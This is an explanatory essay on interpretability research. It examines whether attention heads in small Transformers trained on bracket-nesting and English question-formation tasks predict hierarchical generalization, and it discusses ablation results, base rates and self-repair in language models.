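EQUAL-COUNT: true if o(n) = c(n), otherwise false

NESTED: true if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n, otherwise false

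The string "())(" separates them:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The depth ends at 0, so EQUAL-COUNT gives "true". NESTED gives "false", because the depth falls to −1 at the third token, a closing bracket with nothing to close. Li and colleagues call any token with a depth below zero a violation.

Every correctly nested string also has equal counts, so there are only three kinds of string: nested, unequal, and equal but badly nested. The training data contain the first two kinds in equal numbers, and both rules classify all of them correctly. The OOD set contains only the third kind, which EQUAL-COUNT labels "true" and NESTED labels "false". Li and colleagues define OOD accuracy as the share of these strings that a model labels "false", so a model that follows NESTED scores 100% and one that follows EQUAL-COUNT scores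 0%.

A model that rejected every unusual string would also score 100%. A model could plausibly learn to do this because the false training strings are random and much more varied than the true ones. Li and colleagues found that models tend to label OOD strings false at the start of training, though few settle on that answer immediately. A high score is compatible with NESTED but doesn't prove that the model checks nesting.

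The 270 models cover every combination of the following settings:

- one, two or three layers;
- weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01;
- two different numbers of attention heads;
- five sets of random starting weights;
- three random orders of the training data.

Each model trained for five passes over 200,000 different strings of 2 to 40 brackets. The models are tiny (53,000 to 153,000 parameters), and all reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

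### How the models judge unfamiliar strings

On the OOD strings the models behave very differently from one another:

| Behaviour on OOD strings | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled true (EQUAL-COUNT, 0% accuracy) | 61 | 0 | 5 |
| Judged by the first bracket (about 55%) | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 90% labelled false (close to NESTED) | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| Anything else | 11 | 75 | 72 |

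More than half of the models fall into the last row, and only three of the 270 label every OOD string false. Most of the models therefore follow NESTED to some degree rather than completely or not at all, so any count of models that follow it depends on a cut-off.

Depth strongly affects which rule a model learns. No one-layer model learns NESTED. Two-layer models usually lean towards it, and only 2% of them score below 20%. Three-layer models vary the most, and the largest group (20 models) scores below 10%. The number of attention heads makes no detectable difference.

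Weight decay makes models with the same depth behave more alike. With it, every one-layer model learns the EQUAL-COUNT rule, and two-layer models reach high OOD accuracy more reliably. Chance still plays a large part. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data often shifted OOD accuracy by 10 percentage points or more, and by over 90 in the most extreme case. LSTMs trained on the same task varied much less, and all scored above 60%.

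Models that settle on EQUAL-COUNT can do so about as soon as they master the training strings, whereas those that settle on NESTED often get there much later. Researchers had already seen this delay in question formation. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that Transformers strongly prefer rules based on word order. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attributed such results partly to earlier studies ending training too soon, when accuracy on familiar sentences stopped improving. At that point, Murty and colleagues' models moved the main auxiliary in fewer than 40% of the test sentences on average, but with much longer training the average rose to 80% or more. Models of intermediate depth also learned the main-clause rule more often than very shallow or very deep ones.

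### The first-bracket rule and leftover circuits

The 18 one-layer models in the second row of the table label an OOD string true if it begins with "(" and false if it begins with ")". Li and colleagues call this rule FIRST-SYMBOL. The models' accuracy of 55% is not the result of guessing, since all 18 give nearly identical answers string by string.

The 55% is the share of OOD strings that begin with ")". Half of all arrangements of m opening and m closing brackets begin with ")". One in m + 1 arrangements is correctly nested, and all of those begin with "(". Excluding these raises the share that begin with ")" to (m + 1)/(2m), which is 0.55 for m = 10, about the average in these data.

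On familiar strings, FIRST-SYMBOL alone would be right only 75% of the time, since every true string begins with "(" but so do half of the false ones. The 18 models do far better, so they must also use something else. They may use a combined rule, "true if the counts are equal and the string begins with '('", which gives the right answer for every training string. On OOD strings the counts are always equal, so only the first bracket would affect the answer. The training data therefore fit at least one rule besides the two that Li and colleagues set out to compare.

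All 18 models were trained without weight decay, and they make up 60% of the one-layer models trained that way. Most one-layer models seem to pass through a FIRST-SYMBOL phase early on, but it does not last in those trained with weight decay. Li and colleagues infer that the models contain a vestigial circuit, a part of the network that they use early in training but no longer need by the end. Checking the first bracket would help a model that has not yet learned to count. Once the model can count, the check would add nothing to its accuracy on familiar strings, so weight decay would tend to remove the circuit.

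This account fits the behaviour well, but Li and colleagues did not isolate the circuit. They also confirmed the early phase at only five training checkpoints. Between those checkpoints, they inferred it from an out-of-distribution accuracy of 54% to 56%, which another rule could also produce.

Other networks contain leftovers of this kind. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, 2023) studied neurons that respond mainly to one category of input. They appear in the first few passes through the data, then become rarer without disappearing. Suppressing them early disrupts training, but suppressing them later has little effect on final accuracy. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) examined small networks that learned arithmetic from data with some wrong answers. The networks used identifiable neurons to memorise the wrong answers, and weight decay reduced the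 number of these neurons.

However, a circuit can shrink under a weight penalty even if it contains no leftover parts. *MINAR* (2026) describes a network that learned a standard method for finding shortest paths. Early in training, the network developed a circuit that worked on new problems. This circuit was much larger than the final one, but its extra parameters were necessary at that stage. Further training with a penalty on the weights condensed it.

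Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, provide more direct evidence that one model can contain two competing rules. They took a question-forming Transformer partway through training, when it moved the main auxiliary in 30% of the OOD sentences, and searched for sets of attention heads to switch off without changing its weights. The model moved the main auxiliary in every OOD sentence with one set switched off, and in none with another set switched off, though in the second case it still answered every familiar sentence correctly.

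Ahuja and colleagues could still find both smaller networks through most of training, even as the full model moved towards the main-clause rule. When they added 10,000 training examples that fitted only that rule, they could no longer find a network that followed the first-auxiliary rule. The same search found neither rule in untrained networks, so the search itself did not create them. But it did use examples of the behaviour it was looking for, so it shows which rules some of the heads can carry out together. It does not show how much each set of heads contributes in the intact model.

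If two rules can coexist in this way, a head that is active on familiar inputs may help implement a rule that the model does not follow on unfamiliar ones. The attention pattern could then point to the wrong rule, so its value as a predictor needs testing across many models.

### Heads that separate violations from other tokens

Each string ends with a special end token, and Li and colleagues examined how much attention each head gives to the brackets from there. They considered only strings that contain both violations and other tokens. A head separates the two groups in a string if some threshold weight has all the violations on one side and all the other brackets on the other. If V is the set of violations, U the set of other brackets, and aⱼ the weight on token j, this means that one of the following holds:

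min of aⱼ over V > max of aⱼ over U

min of aⱼ over U > max of aⱼ over V

A head is hierarchical if it consistently separates the groups in this way in at least 80% of the relevant strings. The definition depends only on the order of the weights, so the head may favour violations by a small margin. But a head is unlikely to meet it by chance. With ten violations and ten other brackets, a random ordering of the weights would separate the groups about once in 92,000 strings. A head that merely favoured early or late tokens would also often get the order wrong, because the depth can fall below zero several times in one string.

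Li and colleagues distinguish two types. A violation-detecting head gives more attention to violations than to other tokens. A sign-matching head does so only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise favours the tokens that are not violations. Two strings show the difference:

| String | Depths | Violations | Violation-detecting head attends to | Sign-matching head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
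|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 3rd token | 3rd | 1st, 2nd, 4th |
|)))( | 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −2 | 3rd to 6th tokens | 3rd to 6th | 3rd to 6th |

In the first string the last bracket has a depth of 0, so the sign-matching head attends to the three tokens that are not violations. In the second string the last bracket has a depth of −2, so the sign-matching head attends to the violations instead, and the two heads attend to the same tokens. The second string has two opening and four closing brackets, so both rules label it false and it could appear in training.

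Among the models with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81% have only sign-matching heads, 9% have only violation-detecting heads, and 8% have both. Violation-detecting heads are rarer, even though they are the more intuitive type.

Every OOD string ends at a depth of 0, so a sign-matching head that kept its pattern would always attend to the tokens that are not violations. But a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings consistently favour violations on OOD strings. No violation-detecting head switched in the opposite direction. A head's type on familiar inputs does not always predict even that head's attention on unfamiliar ones.

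### From heads to rules

It makes sense to expect hierarchical heads in models that follow NESTED. A model needs only the depth at the end of the string to check whether the counts are equal, but to check nesting it needs to detect whether the depth fell below zero anywhere in the string, which is what separates violations from other tokens. Still, a hierarchical head is only a hint that a model follows NESTED. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) found that models can represent depth and hardly use it.

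The same reasoning may explain why one-layer models never learn NESTED. Li and colleagues found no hierarchical heads in the first layer of any model, so one-layer models have none. In the first layer, a token's vector contains only its own identity and position. Whether a closing bracket is a violation depends on the brackets before it, so a head can't select violations until an earlier layer has gathered information about those brackets.

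Among the 180 models with two or three layers, those with at least one head that was hierarchical on familiar strings were more likely to follow NESTED on OOD strings. This held for both types of head, and for two-layer and three-layer models separately. Nearly all models with a hierarchical head labelled most OOD strings false, but about a third of the models that labelled most OOD strings false had no hierarchical head. This is unsurprising, because a Transformer can track nesting with uniform attention.

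Murty and colleagues had earlier compared several internal measures as signs of hierarchical generalization. One was how sharply a model's attention focuses on a few tokens, averaged over all its heads. Attention grew sharper during training at every depth and became sharpest in shallow models that never learned the main-clause rule. A more specific measure scores how closely a model's computation resembles one that combines words along the branches of a tree. It worked better, and was highest at the depth that generalized best. The attention heads in Li and colleagues' study are similarly specific to the structure the rule depends on. They also distinguish individual models, whereas Murty and colleagues compared depths.

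### The same approach in English questions

The second task tests whether the approach works outside brackets. Its 79 language models follow the training procedure of *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), which studied why Transformers with the same design learn different rules for forming questions. Each model has six layers of eight heads and about 19 million parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest bracket model. It reads a statement followed by a marker indicating that a question should follow, then writes the question word by word.

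Qin and colleagues traced the choice of rule to a second task in the training data, in which the model repeats a statement. Some of these statements have a clause in the middle of the main clause, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Without such statements, none of the models trained from the 50 random seeds learned the main-clause rule. When all the repeated statements were of this kind, most models learned it. So an OOD sentence in the question task can have a familiar structure. The model may have repeated many statements like it, but it has never turned one into a question.

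With a mixture of statement types, the outcome depended on the seed. Some runs settled into applying a given rule to all or none of the OOD sentences. Others kept switching between the two rules throughout training, though their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed stable. Li and colleagues tested every model after 300,000 training steps. If a run was still switching, they might have recorded a different rule a few thousand steps later, which would limit how well any attention pattern could predict the recorded rule.

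Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend from the marker to the main auxiliary just before the model starts the question. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the main auxiliary is "does". They counted a head if it gave the main auxiliary more than 20% of its attention in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They searched only the first three layers and found at least one such head in 59 of the 79 models.

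On OOD sentences, models with such a head gave the main auxiliary a higher average probability of being the first word of the question than models without one. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). It remained positive when Li and colleagues varied the definition's attention cut-off from 2.5% to 40% and its required share of sentences from 50% to 100%.

The "Main Auxiliary-Detecting head" may instead be detecting the first auxiliary, because the two are the same word in every familiar sentence. A model that follows the first-auxiliary rule also needs to find that word. The ambiguous-word heads in Pythia raised the same problem, because the clue always came directly before the ambiguous word. Across the 79 models, attention to the main auxiliary is associated with the main-clause rule, but familiar sentences can't show whether the head identifies the word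 by its place in the sentence structure or in the word order.

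## How much does the attention pattern add to the prediction?

Models with a hierarchical head follow the hierarchical rule more often than models without one. How useful this is for forecasting depends on how accurately someone could predict a model's behaviour without looking at attention. One simple alternative is to predict the most common outcome for every model. Another is to predict from the model's depth and weight decay, which researchers know before training.

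Three quantities help with the comparison:

- **precision**: of the models with the head, the share that follow the rule;
- **recall**: of the models that follow the rule, the share that have the head;
- **base rate**: of all the models, the share that follow the rule.

A precision of 76% would be no better than picking models at random if the base rate were also 76%.

### The base rate in the bracket task

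Li and colleagues predicted that a model would follow NESTED if at least one of its heads was hierarchical on familiar strings. They counted a model as following NESTED if it labelled more than half of the OOD strings false. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, these predictions had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.68.

The base rate follows from these figures and the number of models with a head, because there are two ways to calculate how many followers have one:

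precision × (models with a head) = recall × (followers)

In the bracket population, 89 models have a sign-matching or violation-detecting head. They make up 98% of the models with any hierarchical head, so there must be 91 of those. About 87 of the 91 are followers (0.96 × 91), which implies about 128 followers in all (87 / 0.68). The counts below are therefore a reconstruction from rounded figures:

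| Bracket task | Follows NESTED | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 87 | 4 | 91 |
| No hierarchical head | 41 | 48 | 89 |
| Total | 128 | 52 | 180 |

Of all the models, 71% follow NESTED. The share is 96% among models with a hierarchical head and 46% among those without one. Predicting a model's behaviour from whether it has the head is correct for 135 models, compared with 128 for predicting NESTED every time.

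Depth alone might predict behaviour about as well. Only 2% of the two-layer models score below 20% on the OOD strings, so up to 88 of the 90 could count as followers. In that case, predicting NESTED for every two-layer model would have a precision of 98% and a recall of 69%. The true figures may be lower, since some two-layer models could score between 20% and 50%.

Li and colleagues also tried the forecast with heads that are hierarchical on the OOD strings themselves, rather than on familiar ones. Precision was 0.94, but recall fell to 0.53. Of the heads that are hierarchical on familiar strings, 23% are not hierarchical on OOD strings, so fewer models qualify and the forecast misses more followers.

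### The base rate in the question task

Of the 79 question-forming models, 59 have a head that attends strongly to the main auxiliary. As a forecast of the main-clause rule, this head has a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Only one set of whole numbers fits these figures, so this table is again a reconstruction, but an exact one:

| Question task | Follows the main-clause rule | Does not | Total |
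|---|---|---|---|
| Head present | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| Head absent | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 53 | 26 | 79 |

Of the 79 models, 67% follow the main-clause rule, so the head's precision of 76% is only nine percentage points better than picking models at random. Li and colleagues call the head "a reliable positive signal" in both tasks, which seems fair for brackets but generous here. The head's absence is more informative, since only 40% of the models without it follow the main-clause rule, though that figure rests on 20 models. Predicting from the head's presence or absence is right for 57 models, compared with 53 for always predicting the main-clause rule.

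The head is also present in 14 of the 26 models that don't follow the main-clause rule. Those 14 models may use it to find the first auxiliary, which in familiar sentences is also the main-clause auxiliary.

### Tests on held-out models

These counts describe models that the researchers had already examined. A stricter test is to fit a predictor on some models and score it on others. Li and colleagues did this with three kinds of predictor: the hierarchical head, a set of simple attention statistics, and the training settings alone.

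The statistics are numerical summaries of attention on familiar inputs, chosen without reference to nesting. One example would be a measure of how sharply attention focuses, like the one Murty and colleagues used. A random forest, a standard method that averages the answers of many decision trees, turned the statistics into a forecast. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the statistics.

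The researchers held models back in two ways. They either split the population at random or held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay. The AUROC scores for the bracket task were very different:

| Predictor | Random split | Whole setting held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Random forest on attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

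In a random split, nearly every test model has settings similar to those of some models used for fitting. A predictor based on settings needs to learn only the usual outcome for each combination, and some combinations always turn out the same way. For example, no one-layer model learns NESTED, while all two-layer models with the strongest weight decay do.

The random split also includes the one-layer models, which make the head look like a better predictor. For a yes-or-no predictor, with ties counting half, the AUROC is the average of the share of followers that have the head and the share of non-followers that lack it. In the reconstructed bracket table, these shares are 0.68 and 0.92, so the AUROC is 0.80. None of the 90 one-layer models has a hierarchical head or follows NESTED. Adding them raises the second share to 0.97 and the AUROC to 0.83, although the head is no better at distinguishing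 followers from non-followers among the deeper models.

When a whole setting is held out, all the test models have the same depth and weight decay. Only the number of attention heads per layer still varies, and it makes no detectable difference to the rule a model learns. Predictions from the settings therefore can't do much better than guessing. Their score of 0.54 is expected, while predictions from the head still score 0.73.

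The random split tests how well one can predict the behaviour of another model with familiar settings, which is best done by looking up how similar models turned out. The held-out settings test whether anything distinguishes models that share a depth and weight decay, when the predictor was not fitted on that combination. Someone who has trained dozens of models with the same settings would therefore predict better from those results than from attention patterns. Attention patterns are the better guide for a new combination of settings, or for choosing between two runs that differ only in their random seeds.

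### Comparing models with the same settings

The attention pattern thus carries some information that the training settings don't. Li and colleagues also checked this by comparing models with and without a hierarchical head that had the same depth and weight decay. Six combinations of depth and weight decay have more than one layer, with 30 models each. In one of these, two layers with the strongest weight decay, every model learns NESTED, so the attention pattern can't improve the prediction.

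The other five combinations contain models on both sides of 50% OOD accuracy. In each, the median accuracy of models without a hierarchical head is no higher than the lower quartile of models with one. The groups are small, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers report a statistically significant difference for one combination (three layers with a weight decay of 0.001) and for several larger groups, such as all the three-layer models.

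Li and colleagues add that such comparisons may understate the importance of the heads. Some settings may favour NESTED because they allow hierarchical heads to develop, and holding the settings fixed hides that part of the connection. This may well be true, but it concerns what causes the behaviour. A forecaster who already knows the settings gains only the information that the head adds to them.

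The problem hardly arises in the question task, because the models share their training settings. In the held-out test, the head scored 0.76 and the attention statistics scored 0.72. The reconstructed table gives only 0.66 for whether a model has the head at all, so the score seems to depend on how one measures the head and defines the outcome. All these scores are better than guessing, but none is high enough for a confident prediction about a single model.

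### Does it help that the head is interpretable?

Li and colleagues looked for hierarchical heads because a model has to detect violations to check nesting. If this were the main reason the forecast works, one might expect the head to predict better than statistics unrelated to nesting. It did slightly worse in both tests of the bracket task and slightly better in the question task. The gaps are between 0.02 and 0.04, too small to show which predicts better with populations of this size.

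The head's success as a predictor is therefore not enough to show that the interpretation is correct. Attention in models that follow NESTED may differ more generally from attention in the other models, and hierarchical heads may be just one part of that difference. Li and colleagues describe the hierarchical head as one instance of a broader predictive signal.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely test their findings against explicit alternatives of this sort. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations while scanning its brain. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. According to the paper, several common interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random, untrained weights. The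 bracket-head finding passes one check that the salmon finding would fail, because the heads predict a separate behaviour in models that weren't used to fit the predictor. But this doesn't show that the word "hierarchical" describes what makes the prediction work.

The comparison doesn't count against the interpretation either. A hierarchical head changes a model's attention statistics, so the random forest may be picking up the same heads indirectly. The forest also needs other models whose OOD behaviour is already known, so that it can learn which statistics go with which rule. The interpretation doesn't need them, because a researcher could work out from the task that a head which separates violations points to NESTED before testing any model on OOD strings. It would therefore give a forecast even if there were only one model, though nobody could say how far to trust it.

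The choice of baseline matters in large language models too. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and edited the prompts to find their causes. AI agents then tried to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

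In the bracket task, the closest thing to a transcript is a model's answers to familiar strings. The task is designed so that these answers are almost useless for prediction, so the attention patterns were measured against a weaker baseline than they would be in most language models.

### What counts as following the rule

The precision of 0.96 also depends on a lenient definition of success. A model that wrongly accepts 45% of the badly nested strings still counts as a follower of NESTED. Only 28 of the 270 bracket models (10.4%) label at least 90% of the OOD strings false, so about 100 of the 128 followers label less than 90% of them false.

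If following NESTED required 90% accuracy, only 28 models would qualify. Since 91 models have a hierarchical head, the head's precision could be at most 31%. The base rate would also fall, to 16% of the two- and three-layer models, so the head might still be informative, but it would no longer be a nearly certain sign that a model follows NESTED. The head reliably predicts that a model will reject most badly nested strings, which is weaker than checking nesting correctly.

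Applying the 50% cut-off to the one-layer models would cause a different problem. Some of these models judge a string by its first bracket and label about 55% of the OOD strings false, so they would count as followers of NESTED even though they ignore nesting. For the held-out tests, Li and colleagues instead predicted whether a model belongs to the NESTED cluster. They found the clusters by mapping the models so that those with similar answers on OOD strings lie close together. The first-bracket models form a separate group on this map.

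The researchers see the clusters as support for the view that models either follow a rule or don't, with little in between. The accuracy scores fit this view less well, because 147 of the 180 models with two or three layers neither accept every OOD string nor reject at least 90% of them. So unless the NESTED cluster is very small, it must also include many models that follow the rule only approximately.

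The significance tests on models with the same depth or weight decay compare the full range of OOD accuracies, so they don't depend on the cut-off for NESTED. In the question task, the result also held under different definitions of the head, but that doesn't show whether it depends on how the outcome is defined.

The researchers also chose the two rules themselves and defined hierarchical heads with one of them in mind. In their 2024 workshop paper, Li and colleagues already describe the task as one where models can learn either a counting rule or a hierarchical one. The attention pattern therefore helped them choose between two known rules, which is much easier than working out an unknown rule from a model's internals. Li and colleagues acknowledge that interpretable structure is harder to identify when nobody knows in advance how models might behave on unfamiliar inputs.

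One-layer models have no hierarchical heads, which correctly suggests that they don't follow NESTED. But it doesn't help predict that some of them would judge a string by its first bracket while most of the others would count brackets. The researchers discovered the first-bracket rule from the models' answers to the OOD strings.

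## What happens to the behaviour when the attention pattern is removed?

If hierarchical heads help a bracket model check nesting, the model should accept more badly nested strings when those heads' attention patterns are removed. Li and colleagues tested this by making the models' attention weights uniform. Some models then accepted more of these strings, but others accepted fewer.

### Flattening every head at once

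Li and colleagues flattened all the heads in a model, including the non-hierarchical ones. Some models have no hierarchical heads and others have several, so ablating only those heads would have been a larger intervention in some models than in others. Also, if a model has two heads of the same type, flattening only one leaves the other in place.

The drawback is that nobody can trace the result to a particular head. Li and colleagues acknowledge that hierarchical heads may often occur together with other heads that matter more.

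Flattening leaves the value vectors, the output matrices and the feed-forward networks as they were. In principle, these are enough to check nesting. Suppose that the first layer gives opening brackets a value of 1 and closing brackets a value of −1. With uniform attention, each token receives the average of the values so far, which is negative exactly when the depth is negative. The feed-forward network can turn a negative average into a flag of 1 and anything else into 0. In the second layer, the end token averages the flags, and any result above zero means that the string contains a violation. For the string "())(", leaving out the start and end markers:

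| Token | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average so far | 1 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Flag | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The flags average 0.25, so the model can reject the string even though no head attends to the third token more than to the others. Wen and colleagues proved something similar for models that predict the next bracket. But the bracket classifiers were trained with ordinary attention, and nothing forced their values to work this way. The ablation tests how well each trained model performs without its attention patterns, not whether some other model could perform well without them.

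### Opposite effects for the two head types

Li and colleagues grouped the models by how their heads attend on out-of-distribution (OOD) strings, then flattened the attention patterns. OOD accuracy fell in models with violation-detecting heads and rose in models with sign-matching heads. They conclude that violation detection supports the NESTED rule and sign-matching attention interferes with it, even though both types of attention are about equally associated with following the rule.

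A sign-matching head could plausibly do harm here. On OOD strings, it attends more to the tokens that are not violations, so flattening its attention increases the share that goes to violations.

Two further checks found effects in the same directions. In the first, Li and colleagues flattened one head at a time and recorded, for each model, the head with the largest effect on OOD accuracy. The effects were smaller than with all heads flattened, especially in models with two or more hierarchical heads. This check ties the result more closely to the hierarchical heads. In the second, they gave each head its average pattern over the OOD strings. Violations occur in different places in different strings, so an average pattern can't pick them out in a particular string.

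A rise in OOD accuracy means only that the model labels more of the OOD strings false. The ablated models still classify nearly all familiar strings correctly, and half of those are true, so they have not started to reject everything. But they could have become more likely to reject strings that look unusual, which would raise OOD accuracy even if they were no better at checking nesting.

### The heads that predict are not quite the heads that interfere

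The forecasts of the rule used heads that are hierarchical on familiar strings. When Li and colleagues grouped the models by these heads instead, the reversal disappeared:

| Strings used to classify the heads | Violation-detecting | Sign-matching |
|---|---|---|
| OOD strings | OOD accuracy falls | OOD accuracy rises |
| Familiar strings | OOD accuracy tends to fall | OOD accuracy tends to fall |

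Part of the reason is that heads behave differently on the two kinds of string. A quarter of sign-matching heads switch to favouring violations on OOD strings, and so join the group whose ablation does damage. Of the hierarchical heads, 23% lose their pattern on OOD strings. If sign-matching heads lose theirs at the same rate, only about half of them keep it.

The OOD group also includes heads that the other grouping leaves out. All OOD strings end at depth 0, so any head that consistently favours non-violations on them counts as sign-matching, even if it never matched signs on familiar strings. The two rows of the table therefore describe overlapping but different sets of models.

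This weakens the most striking reading of the study, that the attention pattern that predicts a rule also suppresses it. The prediction comes from attention on familiar strings, and ablating the heads found on those strings mostly suggests that they support the rule. The suppression appears for heads found on OOD strings. Those heads are also associated with NESTED, so their correlation with the rule doesn't match their causal effect. But someone who has already run a model on OOD strings has its answers and doesn't need the heads to predict them.

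Some individual models probably fit the stronger reading, with a head that matches signs on familiar strings, keeps its pattern on OOD strings and lowers accuracy on them. The group results suggest that such models are not typical.

### Small effects on familiar strings

Flattening all attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only about half a percentage point on average. Among models with a classified head type, the median loss was around 10 strings in 1,000 and the largest was 77 in 1,000. The effects on familiar and OOD strings were only weakly correlated (0.24), so a researcher could have predicted very little about the second from the first.

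Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain redundant backup circuits, which make up for the lost attention on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. A simpler possible explanation is that every familiar string can be classified correctly by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets, which a uniform average does well. A model could therefore keep its accuracy without any backup, because selective attention doesn't affect the answer on these strings. Accuracy on familiar strings also barely varies, starting at 99% or more in every model and mostly staying close to that, which is likely to make the correlation low.

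Under either explanation, ablating a component on familiar inputs can fail to show that it matters on other inputs. Li and colleagues conclude that such a negative result is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

### No visible effect in the question task

Of the 79 question-forming models, 59 have heads that attend strongly to the main auxiliary. Li and colleagues ablated only those heads and measured the average change in the probability that a model gives to the main auxiliary as the first word of an OOD question. Replacing the heads' attention patterns with average ones raised this probability by 0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 0.9), and replacing them with uniform attention lowered it by 0.7 points (−2.0 to 0.4). Neither change was statistically significant. Ablating one head at a time did not change the conclusion, and all 59 models still formed every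 familiar question correctly.

By the counts reconstructed earlier, 76% of the models with such a head follow the main-clause rule, against 40% of those without one. Even a fall of two points would be small next to that difference, so flattening the heads does not remove it. An average change near zero could still combine rises in some models with falls in others.

The English task therefore confirms that a pattern can predict a rule even when the behaviour doesn't depend on that pattern in an ablation test. It doesn't reproduce the reversal, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and they call the bracket finding "not a general result but a proof of existence".

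The ablation was also narrower than in the bracket task. It left intact any head in the last three layers, which the search did not cover, and any head that just missed the attention cut-off. Such a head could have supplied the same information.

### When other parts of the network make up for the loss

Researchers have found this kind of compensation, which they call self-repair, in larger language models. *The Hydra Effect* replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often raised the score of the model's preferred word more than it had before the replacement. Late feed-forward networks, which usually lower that score, lowered it less. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

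Some researchers had attributed such backups to dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off, but this model was trained without dropout. The paper warns that a component can be important even if ablating it has little effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head's output directly raises the score of the correct next token with how much that score falls when they replace the output with the same head's output on an unrelated text. In their example, a head contributes 0.5 directly, but the score falls by only 0.2 after the replacement, so later parts of the model have made up for 0.3.

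The amount of repair varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head even though its output had favoured the correct token.

Some of the repair involves no other head. Before a language model computes its output scores, a normalisation step rescales the final vector to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shorten that vector, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair.

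Given these findings, the improvement in some bracket models after ablation doesn't prove that the ablated head was pushing the model away from the right answer. But overcorrection alone would not easily explain the bracket results, because it would have to occur mainly in the models with sign-matching heads, while the models with violation-detecting heads got worse under the same treatment.

#### Backups that look irrelevant

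The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, help produce that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the correct name normally scores 2.57 higher than the other name, and that removing all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three name movers and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

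The excess is an interaction. If D(A) is the damage from removing component A, then for two components:

interaction = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

Suppose either of two heads, A and B, can supply the answer alone. Removing either one does no damage, but removing both does 2 points of damage. Removing one head at a time therefore misses the whole interaction of 2 points. With more components, there are also interaction terms for every group of three, four and so on, so testing all the combinations soon becomes impossible.

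Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In the case they constructed, the two have the same activation and the same local influence on the output, and ablating either one has no effect, so no score based on these measurements can tell them apart. After the main components are removed, ablating the backup does damage, but ablating the irrelevant component still does not.

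Gong and colleagues use this difference by ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. The ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method restricted to the intact model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. The AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers specifically, not to damage in general.

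Flattening every attention head at once, as in the bracket task, avoids part of this problem because no other head can compensate with a selective pattern. The feed-forward networks can still compensate, however, and interactions between heads become harder to see. If one head supports NESTED and another interferes with it, the result shows only their combined effect. In the question task, most heads stay intact, so they could still compensate.

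#### Compensation or a brake coming off?

Some of the repair comes from parts that were already active. In the same name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to give. Removing the name movers weakens the model's prediction of that name, so these heads suppress it less.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and located one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the strength of that signal gradually. A strength λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Within that range, the contribution E of a later component to the right answer was close to a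 straight line:

E(λ) = b + gλ

As an invented example, suppose the component's constants are b = 0.5 and g = −1.5. In the intact model the component contributes −1, so it works against the right answer. With the signal removed, it contributes 0.5. The component responds to the signal in the same way throughout, but a researcher who compared only these two points might think that a backup had switched on.

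Of the 81 later components the neurons could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads the method could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

This is good evidence that much of what looks like repair is opposition already present in the intact model. The evidence that this explains all repair is more limited, because it comes from one true-or-false task and one circuit, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the true-or-false components for their links to words about truth. A completely dormant backup, as in the proof by Gong and colleagues, remains possible, though real backups may rarely be completely inactive.

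### How much does an ablation remove?

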